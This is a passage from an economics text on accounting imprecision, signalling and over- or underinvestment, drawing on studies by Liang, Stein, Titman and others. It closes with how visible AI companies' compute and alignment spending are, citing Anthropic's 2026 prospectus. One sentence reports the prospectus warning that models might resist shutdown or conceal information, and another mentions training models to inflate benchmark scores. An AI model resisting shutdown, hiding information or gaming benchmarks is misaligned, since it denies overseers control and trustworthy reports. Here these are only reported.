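Some imprecision can help even when the errors don't follow a normal distribution. *Imprecision in Accounting Measurement*, Gee's slides on the paper by Kanodia, Singh and Spero, describes a second version in which the report is either exact or completely uninformative. A small chance of an uninformative report still makes investment more efficient. If investors can tell which kind of report they have, the manager invests (1 + 2γq)θ/c, where q is the probability that the report is exact. Investment falls steadily as q falls, and the best q is one half. The best amount of imprecision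 differs between the two versions because it depends on the form the imprecision takes.

### Estimates from company accounts

Liang applies the version with normal errors to American listed companies from 1986 to 2015, leaving out financial and regulated firms. The capital spending sample has 40,469 annual observations from 6,116 firms, and the R&D sample has 25,403 from 3,996. Liang measures capital spending relative to the firm's existing plant and equipment, and R&D relative to sales. Liang then takes logarithms and subtracts each firm's average and each year's average.

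The model has five unknown numbers, including γ, c and the size of the errors. Liang simulates firms with many combinations of these numbers, then picks the combination that best reproduces seven statistics from the real data, including the variance of stock returns and the covariance between earnings and investment, which measures how much the two move together.

The estimate of γ is 2.57 for capital spending and 5.83 for R&D, so most of the revenue from both arrives after the owners have sold. The next table shows B in k = Bθ, which measures how strongly investment responds to productivity.

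| | Capital spending | R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Response if reports were exact | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Estimated actual response | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| First-best response | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Response if investors knew productivity but reports had errors | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Estimated size of errors | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Best size of errors | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Liang concludes that measurement errors have reduced overinvestment. Firms invest 28.6% less in capital and 4.9% less in R&D than they would if reports were exact. This eliminates about two thirds of the excess over the first-best level for capital spending and about a tenth for R&D.

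Firms still overinvest when spending is measured imprecisely, by about 24% in capital spending and 78% in R&D. Liang estimates that they lose about 5% of the possible gain from capital spending and 59% of the possible gain from R&D. If spending were reported exactly, they would lose about 52% and 73%.

Liang finds that firms would reach the first best if accounting were 6% less precise for capital spending and 20% less precise for R&D. These percentages are the increase in errors as a share of the spread in productivity. The errors themselves would grow by about an eighth for capital spending and more than double for R&D.

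According to Liang, this would raise investors' welfare by 4.2% for capital spending and 22% for R&D. Liang measures these gains in standard deviations of the share price, so they don't mean firms would be worth 4.2% or 22% more.

### How far the numbers depend on the model

A later version, Liang's 2020 doctoral dissertation *How Much Does Imprecision in Accounting Measurement Enhance Value?*, keeps the 28.6% and 4.9% figures but changes the recommended loss of precision to 4 and 19.5 percentage points. The change may be only rounding, since the estimates in the 2019 version imply a best error size for capital spending of about 0.274, slightly less than the 0.28 it reports.

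That small difference matters a great deal in the model because when γ is above 2, as in both samples, the same accounts can lead to more than one equilibrium. If investors expect firms to respond strongly to productivity, they take reports seriously, so firms do respond strongly. If they expect a weak response, they treat reports as mostly error, and firms have little reason to invest.

For capital spending, the 2019 estimates imply one equilibrium at the current error size of 0.25. At 0.274 there are three, in which firms invest 100%, about 67% or about 37% of the first-best amount. Above roughly 0.278, only the equilibrium with the lowest investment remains. At 0.28, the error size Liang reports as best, the equation implies investment of about 35% of the first-best amount. For R&D, the best error size is almost exactly where a similar drop occurs, and slightly larger errors would reduce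 R&D to about 15% of the first-best amount.

The published estimates are rounded, so the exact position of these edges is uncertain, but it would be risky for accounting authorities to aim for the best level. The drop also depends on the form of the errors. In the simple version where reports are either exact or useless, investment declines steadily as useless ones become more common.

The model also fits one statistic badly. In the capital-spending data, the covariance between earnings and investment is 0.118, but the model predicts −0.003. Liang attributes the mismatch to the model's assumption that a firm's productivity in one year is unrelated to its productivity the next. The mismatch matters because this covariance is one of the two statistics Liang uses to estimate the size of the errors.

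For R&D, the estimated errors are probably too small. Liang leaves out the roughly 42% of the total sample with no reported R&D figure, though 9.5% of those observations have patents and so may well involve research. Counting the missing figures as zero makes the errors too large for the model to handle. R&D reporting could therefore be closer to the best level of imprecision than the estimates suggest, or already past it. The estimated effect of errors on R&D is also small relative to its uncertainty. The response falls from 1.03 to 0.98, while the standard error of the first figure is 0.117.

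Because Liang removes each firm's average, the results show that firms adjust their spending too much when prospects change, expanding too much in good years and cutting too much in bad ones. They don't show that firms spend too much in a typical year. The model also sets the price according to the square of the report, so a firm that invests far less than usual gets the same price as one that invests far more, although real investors are unlikely to treat the two alike.

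Liang assumes that the owners sell everything each period. If they sold only half, exact reports would cause 36% overinvestment instead of 72%, and a loss of 13% instead of 52%, based on the other estimates for capital spending. The best share of error in reports would still be 29%, but the firm would gain much less from reaching it.

Other models reach different conclusions about precision. *Information versus Investment* (2022) estimates a model in which managers can both misreport earnings and distort investment. It finds that the best disclosure rules would be stricter than the current ones, although stopping all misreporting would lead managers to distort investment more. *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement*, by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso, studies managers who can withhold bad measurements. Imprecision can make them withhold less, but in the basic model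 it never raises the firm's value.

The argument for errors also applies only when accountants measure what a firm puts into a project. If they could report the later profit, γθk, the price would equal that profit and the manager would choose the first best. Liang and Wen (2007) argue that measures of output, such as an asset's fair value, have a natural advantage over measures of input because they are more comprehensive. But an early estimate of a ten-year research programme's output may be little more than a guess.

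Chicago Booth reports that Kanodia and Haresh Sapra expect more accurate measurement of investment to improve investment in many cases, so Kanodia does not think vaguer accounts are always better. The reason is similar to the earlier one for separating investment from operating cash flows. What investors infer from earnings tends to help investment, while what they infer from net cash flow tends to harm it.

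### Measuring only one kind of spending

Accountants can usually measure a factory more precisely than research or staff training. In the model of tangible and intangible investment described earlier, investors see the factory exactly and know how productive the firm is, so they can predict how much research the manager will do. If the firm also published a noisy figure for research, investors would have no reason to use it to estimate research, just as they ignore the noisy report in the second benchmark.

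Investors might still use an imprecise measure of spending to interpret other figures. In their published paper on intangibles, Kanodia and colleagues find that investors interpret earnings differently when the firm lists intangible spending separately. This changes how share prices respond to the accounts, and therefore how much the firm invests.

In the model of Edmans and colleagues, more precise earnings lead firms to cut intangible investment only above a certain level of precision. A firm is equally likely to be strong or weak, and investors don't know which. A weak firm always has poor earnings. A strong firm can invest in something like staff training, which adds value later but makes poor earnings more likely now. If a strong firm makes a fraction x of the worthwhile investment, its chance of poor earnings is x².

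The firm's report reveals its true earnings with probability p and is otherwise uninformative. A manager who invests more therefore runs a greater risk of looking like the manager of a weak firm. Let G be the value that full investment adds, and D the amount by which a strong firm is worth more than a weak one before investing. The manager makes the full investment only if

p ≤ [2(1 − w)/w] × G/(D + G)

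If w is 0.5, G is $10 million and D is $30 million, the limit is 0.5. More precise reports do no harm below this limit, because the manager already makes every worthwhile investment, but investment falls quickly above it.

| Chance that the report reveals true earnings (p) | Share of worthwhile investment made |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 100% |
| 0.6 | 65% |
| 0.75 | 47% |
| 1 | 33% |

With p = 1, the manager makes only a third of the worthwhile investment. Investors expect this, but they still can't tell a strong firm with poor earnings from a weak one.

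Vague reports also make outside financing more expensive. Outsiders who finance the firm may later have to sell their shares to better-informed traders, so they demand a larger stake to make up for the expected loss. Precise earnings reduce the traders' information advantage. In the example, the manager would still choose p = 0.5 over p = 1 unless a forced sale could involve more than 80% of the firm's shares.

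Edmans and colleagues find that firms with moderately good opportunities have the most reason to choose vague reports. Firms with poor opportunities lose little by cutting investment, while those with excellent opportunities invest fully even if their earnings reports are exact.

Imprecision could also limit crowding out. In the earlier example where a factory and client service compete for engineers (λ = 0.3), the manager's reward for each unit of factory spending is too high if investors see the amount exactly and too low if they can't see it at all. If errors in the report brought that reward to its best level, 0.85, the factory would return to its first-best size and the owners would gain $644,000, more than with either an exact report or none. Spending on clients would still be far too low, because a less precise figure for the factory doesn't help investors see what the firm does for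 its clients.

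## What company data show about visible and hidden investment

If investors take high capital spending as a sign of good prospects, a company's share price should rise when it announces a bigger budget. Researchers have tested this since the 1980s, because many companies announce their capital budgets and share prices respond within days. Data on spending that investors can't see are much harder to find, so there is less evidence about it.

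### Share prices when the news comes out

In *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm*, McConnell and Muscarella (1985) studied 658 announcements of company-wide capital budgets between 1975 and 1981, 547 by industrial firms and 111 by public utilities. They assumed that investors expected no change from the previous budget, so any increase or cut counted as news. They measured the return on the company's shares over two days, the day the news appeared in print and the day before.

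| | Return after a budget increase | Return after a budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| All industrial firms | +1.21% | −1.52% |
| Industrial firms spending mainly on exploration | −0.55% | +1.49% |
| Utilities | −0.09% | −0.13% |

An ordinary two-day return for the industrial firms was about 0.2%. Net of that, announcing a bigger budget added roughly 1% to the share price, and announcing a cut took off about 1.7%. The results were similar when McConnell and Muscarella left out announcements that came with other company news, such as earnings or dividends.

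They concluded that managers choose investments to maximise market value. The main rival theory was that managers want to run bigger companies, in which case investors should dislike bigger budgets. That theory may have been true of exploration, mostly for oil and gas, where taxes and limits on dividends could have encouraged firms to spend too much. But only nine of the exploration announcements were cuts, and a bigger exploration budget might also have been a sign that a company's existing reserves were smaller than investors thought.

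Signalling also predicts a rise in the share price. In Jiang's example with w = 0.5, suppose investors expect a firm with productivity of 10 to invest 13.66, but it invests 27.32. They conclude that its productivity is 20, and the firm's value after costs doubles from $14.33 million to $28.66 million. The rise is justified because the firm is more productive than investors expected, even though it has overspent by 37%.

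It is also unclear whether investors were responding to the planned investment or to news about current earnings, since firms might raise their budgets when their existing business is earning more than expected. McConnell and Muscarella couldn't rule out the second explanation but thought it unlikely, because utilities' budgets should carry the same news about earnings, yet utilities' share prices barely moved. That argument is weaker if regulators don't let utilities keep unexpected profits.

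The utilities' results also bear on Spiegel and Wilkie's model of regulated firms. In that model, a company's market value should change when it invests if spending separates strong firms from weak ones. The utilities' market values did not change, so by that test they were pooling, meaning that strong and weak firms invested alike. A simpler explanation is that regulators let utilities earn only the return that shareholders require, so extra investment did not affect the value of their shares.

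Stein discusses these results because Jensen had used them against the theory of short-termism. Jensen argued that the stock market is not short-sighted, since share prices react positively to news of investment, and that managers who want a high share price therefore have no reason to hold investment back. Stein rejects this conclusion about managers because those with short horizons set a high hurdle for projects, so a project that clears it is especially good news.

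For example, suppose a company's possible projects last one year and are equally likely to return anything from 0 to 100%, while shareholders require 10%. If the company accepts every project that returns more than 10%, investors who hear about a new $1 million project expect it to return 55%, and the company's value rises by about $410,000. If a short horizon leads the company to accept only projects that return more than 65%, investors expect a return of 82.5%, and the value rises by about $660,000, a bigger reaction even though the company is investing too little.

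A share price can therefore rise whether a company is investing too much, too little, or the right amount. A fall is more informative, and some share prices do fall. *Agency Problems and Capital Expenditure Announcements* (Brailsford and Yeoh, 2004) examined 170 announcements by Australian companies between July 1995 and December 1997. It included only investment in physical assets, such as new plant, and excluded R&D and takeovers. Australian companies rarely published regular capital budgets, so each announcement was probably a surprise.

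On average, the shares did not move significantly over the 11 days around the announcement, but returns differed widely between companies. Brailsford and Yeoh ranked the companies by the ratio of market value to book value, which tends to be high when investors expect a company to grow. Shares in the top quarter gained 5.5%, those in the bottom quarter lost 4.2%, and those in the middle half hardly moved. The same companies' shares showed no such gap in a quiet period about a year earlier, so the announcements probably caused it.

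Brailsford and Yeoh note that this fits a signalling model by John and Mishra, in which unexpectedly high investment is good news about a growing firm and bad news about a declining one. In Jiang's example, by contrast, higher investment is always good news. A manager in the bottom quarter who cared about today's price would have had a reason to invest less. If these companies were overspending, it was probably for some reason other than raising today's price.

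Poor growth prospects seem to have mattered more than any tendency of managers to waste spare cash. Among companies with low growth prospects, those with high cash flow lost 2.0% and those with low cash flow lost 1.8%, though neither loss was clearly different from zero.

Announcement studies also miss investments that companies prefer not to publicise. In *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, Titman, Wei and Xie (2003) point out that firms are more likely to announce projects they expect investors to like. Their study instead uses the spending figures in companies' annual accounts and follows the shares for years afterwards.

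### What happens to the shares later

In the signalling models, investors pay a fair price on average, so anyone who buys shares after seeing the spending should earn a normal return. Titman and colleagues found that buyers of shares in high-spending firms earned below-normal returns.

Their sample averaged 1,635 American firms a year and covered share returns from July 1973 to June 1996. They divided each firm's capital spending by its sales and compared the result with the firm's average over the previous three years. They then sorted the firms into five groups, from the largest fall in spending to the largest rise, and compared each firm's return with that of firms of similar size, valuation and recent share performance.

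The two groups of firms that had raised spending least, or cut it, outperformed the two that had raised it most by 0.168% a month, or about 2% a year. The gap stayed close to 2% a year for five years. On their own, the high spenders trailed comparable firms by about 1.3% a year, roughly what McConnell and Muscarella's industrial firms gained in two days. The samples differ, but together the two studies suggest that investors may at first react too favorably to higher spending.

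About a quarter of the first year's gap arose in the 12 trading days around the firms' quarterly earnings announcements. This suggests that the high spenders' earnings disappointed investors. Lower risk is a less likely explanation for their lower returns, since risk should affect returns throughout the year.

Titman and colleagues think investors fail to notice when managers are building empires. The gap was larger among firms with high cash flow or low debt, whose managers have more freedom to waste money, but the differences from other firms were at best marginally significant. The gap vanished for firms sorted between 1984 and 1989, when hostile takeovers were common and managers who wasted money risked losing the company.

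Stock returns from the takeover years don't count against Stein's argument that the threat of takeover shortens managers' horizons, because returns show only whether investors misjudged what a firm was doing. If managers had responded to the threat by cutting client service, and investors had expected it, the shares would still have earned a normal return.

Another possibility is that firms invest more because their shares are already overpriced. Polk and Sapienza, in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, describe a manager who works for shareholders who may sell before the market corrects its mistake. Suppose the market overvalues the firm by a fraction α, the error fades at a rate of p a year, and shareholders sell at a rate of q a year. The manager then treats each unit of investment as worth

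1 + αq/(q + p)

times its true value. This has the same form as the 1 + wΔ in the model of Albagli and colleagues, with w equal to q/(q + p). If the market overvalues the firm by 10% and q and p are both 0.5, which means that shareholders hold for two years on average, w is 0.5 and the manager overvalues investment by 5%. If shareholders hold for only six months on average, w rises to 0.8 and the manager overvalues it by 8%.

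To test this, Polk and Sapienza needed a way to measure whether shares were overpriced. A company's earnings include money it hasn't yet received in cash. When this amount is unusually large for the company's sales, its shares tend to do badly later, which suggests that investors had been paying too much for them. Polk and Sapienza therefore used the unusual part as their measure.

In 31,659 annual observations of American firms from 1963 to 2000, firms that looked more overpriced invested more. A typical rise in measured overpricing (one standard deviation) went with extra investment of about 2% of the firm's existing plant and equipment, or 7% of average investment. The link held after accounting for growth opportunities and cash flow. It also held among firms that had not issued shares, so companies spending cheap money raised from shareholders can't be the whole explanation.

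The link was stronger in firms whose shares changed hands more often, with a coefficient of 0.173 in firms with high turnover and 0.115 in firms with low turnover. The theory predicts this if shareholders in high-turnover firms have short horizons. But the difference is about the same size as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Turnover is also a poor guide to horizons, as Froot and colleagues warned. The evidence from R&D is stronger. The coefficient was about twice as high in firms that do a lot of R&D as in other firms, and Polk and Sapienza expect investors to take longer to correct their mistakes about R&D-heavy firms.

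Neither study isolates signalling. Titman and colleagues attribute the poor returns to empire building, and Polk and Sapienza attribute them to managers exploiting overpriced shares. Both explanations assume that investors make mistakes, which signalling does not require. Some firms may still have been signalling, since a group's average return can be low even if investors judged many of its members correctly. Detecting them would require showing that firms spent beyond the efficient level because investors could not see their productivity. Liang's estimates address that question more directly, but they assume that the signalling model is true.

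### Which kinds of spending change

Studies of total capital spending can't show whether short horizons favour one kind of spending over another. Schymik, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Capital (Mis)allocation, Incentives and Productivity*, compared how American firms divided their investment before and after a change in accounting rules. Until 2005, companies could give executives share options without recording most of the cost. The new rule, FAS 123R, ended this, and many companies replaced some of the options with cash bonuses based on profits.

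The study covers 725 firms from 2000 to 2014. About 80% had a chief executive with unexercised options in 2004, and Schymik and colleagues treat these firms as the ones the rule affected. After the change, their executives waited about two months less for their pay than executives at the other firms. The average wait in the sample was about a year and a half.

Schymik and colleagues sorted investment into seven types according to how quickly each loses value.

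| Type of investment | Value lost each year |
|---|---|
| Land | 0% |
| Buildings | 3% |
| Machinery | 12% |
| Transport equipment | 16% |
| R&D | 20% |
| Computers | 30% |
| Advertising | 60% |

The affected firms shifted their investment towards assets that wear out sooner. For every ten percentage points added to an asset's depreciation rate, their investment in it rose by 5–10% relative to the other firms. This implies that their spending on computers rose by roughly 14–27% relative to spending on buildings. The comparison is between assets within the same firm and year, so a general rise or fall in a firm's investment can't explain the shift.

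The affected firms also became 5–9% less productive than the others. That is a large loss for such a small change in the timing of pay, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed. The investment mix started to shift in 2004, before the rule took effect, perhaps because firms expected it.

These results show that managers' pay can change what a firm invests in, but they don't show that managers favour visible spending. Buildings are among the easiest investments for outsiders to see, while a company can hide advertising in its selling costs. If managers had simply moved money to where investors could see it, spending on buildings should have risen at the expense of advertising, but the opposite happened.

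The type of pay may explain why. A manager with a profit bonus wants high profits this year but gains nothing extra if a new factory impresses investors. By replacing options with bonuses, the companies may have made managers more impatient while reducing their reward for signalling.

Evidence on shares that are about to vest comes closer to measuring w. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found, according to Dessaint and colleagues, that research and capital spending both grew more slowly in quarters when more of an executive's equity vested. Stein's model predicts the slower growth in research spending if investors can't separate research from other costs. The slower growth in capital spending doesn't fit the signalling theory, which predicts a rise. This may be because firms can postpone a factory within a quarter but can't plan a bigger one that quickly.

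Comparisons with private companies give similar results. A study by Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, cited by Schymik and colleagues, found that private firms spend substantially more on capital than listed firms and respond more to new opportunities. If signalling were the main influence on capital spending, listed firms should spend more, because private firms have no daily share price to worry about. Listed firms could still be overspending in particular cases, and the two groups may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

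Canace, Jackson and Ma (2018), in *R&D Investments, Capital Expenditures, and Earnings Thresholds*, found that R&D and capital spending moved in opposite directions when earnings were near a figure that managers try hard not to fall below, such as zero profit or last year's earnings. This does look like a shift from less visible to more visible spending.

Accounting rules could produce this pattern without any signalling. American companies generally have to subtract R&D from earnings at once, but they spread the cost of a machine over its useful life. A company that moves $10 million from R&D to machines that last ten years raises this year's pre-tax earnings by about $9 million. A manager who needed to reach an earnings threshold might do this even if investors could see both amounts.

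### When a cut is good news

Investors sometimes reward a company for cutting investment. Aghamolla and colleagues used a scandal in the American mutual fund industry to test their theory that firms signal strength by investing less. In September 2003, regulators began to investigate illegal trading and eventually implicated 25 fund families. Savers withdrew their money, so the funds had to sell shares in companies that had nothing to do with the scandal.

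Other investors saw these companies' share prices fall but couldn't be sure whether a company was in trouble or its shareholders had sold for unrelated reasons. Its managers were more likely to know. The theory predicts that the sound companies will cut R&D, because troubled ones would find the cuts too costly to copy.

The sample contains 81,574 quarterly observations, from three years before the scandal to three years after. In 11.2% of them, a company cut R&D and either matched analysts' earnings forecast or beat it by no more than one cent. Companies in which the implicated funds held relatively large stakes were 24.9 percentage points more likely to do this. If they were otherwise like the rest of the sample, they would have done it in about 30% of quarters, compared with 5% for the others.

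Shares in these companies rose by 0.9 percentage points more over the three days around the earnings announcement than the size of the earnings surprise would explain. Shares in companies with little exposure to the scandal showed no such extra rise. Exposed companies that beat the forecast by more than three cents had generally not cut R&D to do so, probably because their earnings were strong enough to reassure investors without a cut.

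Aghamolla and colleagues argue that investors learned something from these cuts, unlike investors in Stein's model. The companies that cut R&D outperformed similar companies that had missed their forecasts, and kept their lead for at least two years. They also gradually restored their R&D spending. Their executives had bought more of the company's shares in the quarter of the cut, which fits the idea that they knew the trouble would pass. The later returns are weaker evidence, because a company that meets its forecast may simply be doing better than one that misses it.

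Short horizons made the cuts more likely. Aghamolla and colleagues found that companies were more likely to reach their forecasts by cutting R&D if their shareholders included many funds that had to report their holdings more often after a 2004 rule change. This was especially true of companies that the scandal had also affected. Earlier research had linked the rule change to short-termism.

McConnell and Muscarella found the opposite reaction, with a cut in the capital budget lowering an industrial firm's share price by 1.5%. The two results are compatible if investors were watching announced spending in the earlier study and earnings in the later one. A cut in announced spending would suggest that a company lacked good projects, while a cut in R&D would make its earnings look better.

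However, R&D is only partly hidden. Aghamolla and colleagues took their R&D figures from published accounts, which investors could also read, although such figures are often incomplete. Spending that accounts don't report separately, such as client service, would provide a clearer test of the theory.

### What investors know about the future

Dessaint and colleagues also tested their model, which predicts that better forecasts increase hidden investment if they cover the years when a project pays off. To measure how long projects take, they searched companies' regulatory filings for phrases such as "5-year strategic plan". They found planning periods for 3,925 firms and averaged them by industry. The average was about four and a half years, and industries ranged from one year to eight. They measured the quality of investors' information by how well stock analysts' forecasts predicted later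 earnings, separately for forecasts up to two years ahead and for longer ones.

Firms invested more when forecasts were better over the time span of their projects, whether long or short. In both cases, the effect was stronger where managers had more reason to care about the current share price because of their pay, short-term shareholders, a need to raise money or the threat of takeover.

The effects were weaker at companies whose investment was easier to observe, for instance because they gave guidance on capital spending or published their accounts quickly. This supports the prediction that investors need less information about results when they can see the investment itself. Dessaint and colleagues didn't test whether these companies invested too much.

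In the same study, companies with several divisions gave a larger share of their investment to divisions with long projects when the quality of long-range forecasts improved or that of short-range forecasts declined. The researchers explain this with a model in which the budget is fixed, so more money for one project means less for another. In that model, a manager may even spend too much on the long project if investors are much better informed about it than about the short one. Better information about one kind of work can therefore take money away from another, although the study compares long and short projects, not visible and hidden spending.

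### The missing test

None of these studies tracks both visible and hidden spending in the same firm as its manager's horizon changes. Researchers could use vesting dates to identify when horizons change, but hidden spending would be harder to measure. They would need figures that investors didn't have at the time on work such as client service or training, perhaps from internal budgets or staff records.

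If the theory is right, visible spending should rise and hidden spending should fall as the vesting date approaches. But this pattern would not show that visible spending had crowded out hidden spending, since a shorter horizon can cause both changes separately.

To detect crowding out, researchers would need a change in the reward for visible spending that didn't also change the manager's horizon. A new rule requiring companies to publish an amount they had kept private might provide one. In the model, when w is 0.5 and the two kinds of work compete for the same engineers (λ = 0.3), publishing the visible amount reduces hidden spending from 0.385 to 0.149. If the two kinds of work share nothing, hidden spending stays at 0.5. Researchers could compare firms where the two kinds of work share staff with firms where they don't, and see whether the rule reduces hidden spending only in the first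 group.

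## What investors can see of an AI company's spending

An AI company's largest expense is usually compute, the hardware and computing time it uses to train, study and run its models. It also pays for alignment work, the research and engineering meant to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Investors can learn a lot about spending on compute but very little about spending on alignment.

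The main document for a single company is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the AI system Claude, filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. Investors can use it, its two November amendments, and what other companies publish to sort AI companies' spending by the theory's two questions.

| Type of spending | Can investors see the amount? | Can they see how productive it is? |
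|---|---|---|
| Compute contracts | Mostly | Partly, through revenue |
| Training new models | Partly, because companies combine it with other costs | Partly, through benchmark scores and sales |
| Published safety research | They see the papers but not the cost | Partly, though experts disagree about its value |
| Internal alignment work | No | Rarely |

### Compute contracts

Investors know that Anthropic has promised to spend several hundred billion dollars on compute, but reporters who read the October prospectus reached very different totals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put the total at $542–567 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its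 S-1*, put it at roughly $800 billion. The reporters probably counted different kinds of contract.

The amendments gave higher figures. On November 2 Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that this excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments. By November 10 the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that total, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half is due before the end of 2030.

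Spending is a convincing signal only if a weak firm would find it too costly to copy. Many of Anthropic's contracts seem to meet this condition. Kahn reports that the company must pay much of the money regardless of how much compute it uses, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. A developer that expected weak demand would take a huge risk by signing the same contracts.

Other contracts are easier to leave. Willison (2026) quotes a prospectus from SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Under agreements signed in May 2026, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years. But either company could cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion more. An investor who took the $45 billion as a measure of Anthropic's confidence would overestimate that confidence. The companies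 later signed further deals, and Forlini puts the total at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

The SpaceX contract also shows that a large compute purchase is hard to keep private. Even if a developer publishes nothing, its supplier may have to tell its own shareholders about such an important customer.

### What the compute is for

Investors know less about how a company divides its compute among uses. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. That figure combines the cost of answering customers' requests with the cost of developing new models.

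Kahn divides the spending for the first half of the year into $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure in research and development. The $9.7 billion can't all be compute, because Sacra's numbers imply that Anthropic spent only about $8.9 billion on compute for all purposes in those six months. The larger figure may include salaries and other research costs.

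An investor could try to find the missing figure by subtraction. If all of the $2.4 billion went on compute, about $6.5 billion of compute was left for everything else, such as training models, running experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Alignment research might have received 1% of this ($65 million) or 10% ($650 million), and the published totals would be the same.

Some developers publish separate figures for their research compute. The research group Epoch AI took its figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the prospectuses for their January 2026 stock market listings. Its 2025 figures for Anthropic are less certain because they come from press reports.

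| | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (first nine months of 2025) | Z.ai (first half of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Share spent on research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Share spent on running models for users | 28% | 12% | 3% |

A stock market listing can therefore make research compute visible to investors. But even these figures don't separate work that makes a model more capable from work that makes it safer. Some projects do both, so a company that wanted to publish the split would have to decide how to divide their cost.

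### What benchmark scores reveal

In Jiang's example, investors have to infer a firm's productivity from its spending. They have more information about an AI company. When it releases a model, outsiders can test the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and compare its scores with those of rival models. If the company's compute produced a weak model, investors may find out within days.

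Benchmark scores can weaken the reason to overspend. Suppose that, with probability t, they reveal the firm's productivity before investors set the share price. If they do, the manager can't look more productive by spending more. The signalling premium therefore matters only with probability 1 − t, so the manager invests as if the weight on today's price were w(1 − t) instead of w. If w and t are both 0.5, the firm overspends by 21% instead of 37%.

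Real scores give investors only part of what they want to know, because they measure what a model can do and not how much profit it will make. They also cover only models that already exist, while some of Anthropic's contracts last until the 2040s. Investors can't infer much from a good score this year about whether the company will need that much compute in 2035, so the signalling motive is probably stronger for long contracts than for training the next model.

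Managers can also raise benchmark scores by training a model specifically to do well on popular benchmarks. This is signal-jamming, much like Stein's example of a manager who cuts client service to boost this quarter's earnings. Investors who expect it will trust the scores less, which restores some of the motive to signal through spending.

Revenue is harder to inflate, and Anthropic reports how much it earns per dollar of compute. That ratio fell from $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.72 in the third. Sacra cautions that the ratio isn't a profit margin, because it counts compute used for research as well as for serving customers. A developer could raise it for a while by training fewer new models.

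Still, the ratio can reveal poor results quickly. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links this change to the high price of compute bought at short notice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue was also growing more slowly. Investors could see both the extra spending and its disappointing immediate return.

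### Where alignment work appears in the accounts

Sacra's breakdown of Anthropic's finances covers compute, several kinds of revenue, donations and changes in the value of financing instruments, but it has no separate figure for safety or alignment. Alignment spending is probably counted under research and development, along with the cost of making models more capable.

Anthropic tells investors about safety mostly in words rather than figures. According to Rijo, the first amendment added text on AI safety. Sacra reports that the prospectus warns that models might resist being shut down or conceal information, and that stronger safeguards could delay releases or limit how the company sells its models. Investors can learn from this that safety may cost money, but not how much Anthropic spends on it.

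Critics thought the October prospectus played down AI safety. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic wanted to look like a normal company, and so understated both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to anyone except investors. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic did not expect new shareholders to reward it for spending on safety. But lawyers write prospectuses largely to protect companies from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence of what managers believe.

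Some safety costs never appear as expenses. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Turning such customers away would reduce revenue without adding to expenses, just as Stein's firms do when they charge low prices to win market share. Not all of the lost revenue would count as a safety cost, since some of these customers may have broken only the commercial terms.

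Outsiders know even less about OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which has filed a prospectus confidentially but not published it. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, expects it to list next year. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked accounts, which Zitron (2026) described in June in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.8 billion the year before. It paid $10.6 billion of this to Microsoft, which Zitron thinks was most likely for training models.

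Zitron also lists the cost of revenue, marketing and administration, but not safety. OpenAI's plans for future compute are better known. The company has told investors that it will put about $600 billion into AI infrastructure by 2030, according to the Chinese-language report *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026).

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have published accounts for years. In 2025 Alphabet's capital spending was about $91 billion and Meta's was about $72 billion. Much of this paid for AI, but the totals also cover equipment for search, advertising and social media. Alphabet includes the cost of developing its general AI models in shared costs that it doesn't assign to any one business. Meta publishes separate results for its virtual-reality division but not for AI. Neither company reports what it spends on alignment.

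A published figure for safety spending may not help investors much. In September 2021, Facebook (now Meta) announced that it had spent more than $13 billion on "safety and security" since 2016. The figure covered a broad range of work, including the removal of harmful posts, and outsiders could not check which costs it included. An AI company that published an alignment budget would face the same temptation to include routine work.

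### Estimating safety work from outside

Because the companies give no figure, outsiders have tried to estimate safety work by counting people. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested in March that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, or at most a few hundred people. Olson described investment in these jobs as a rounding error next to spending on making AI systems more powerful.

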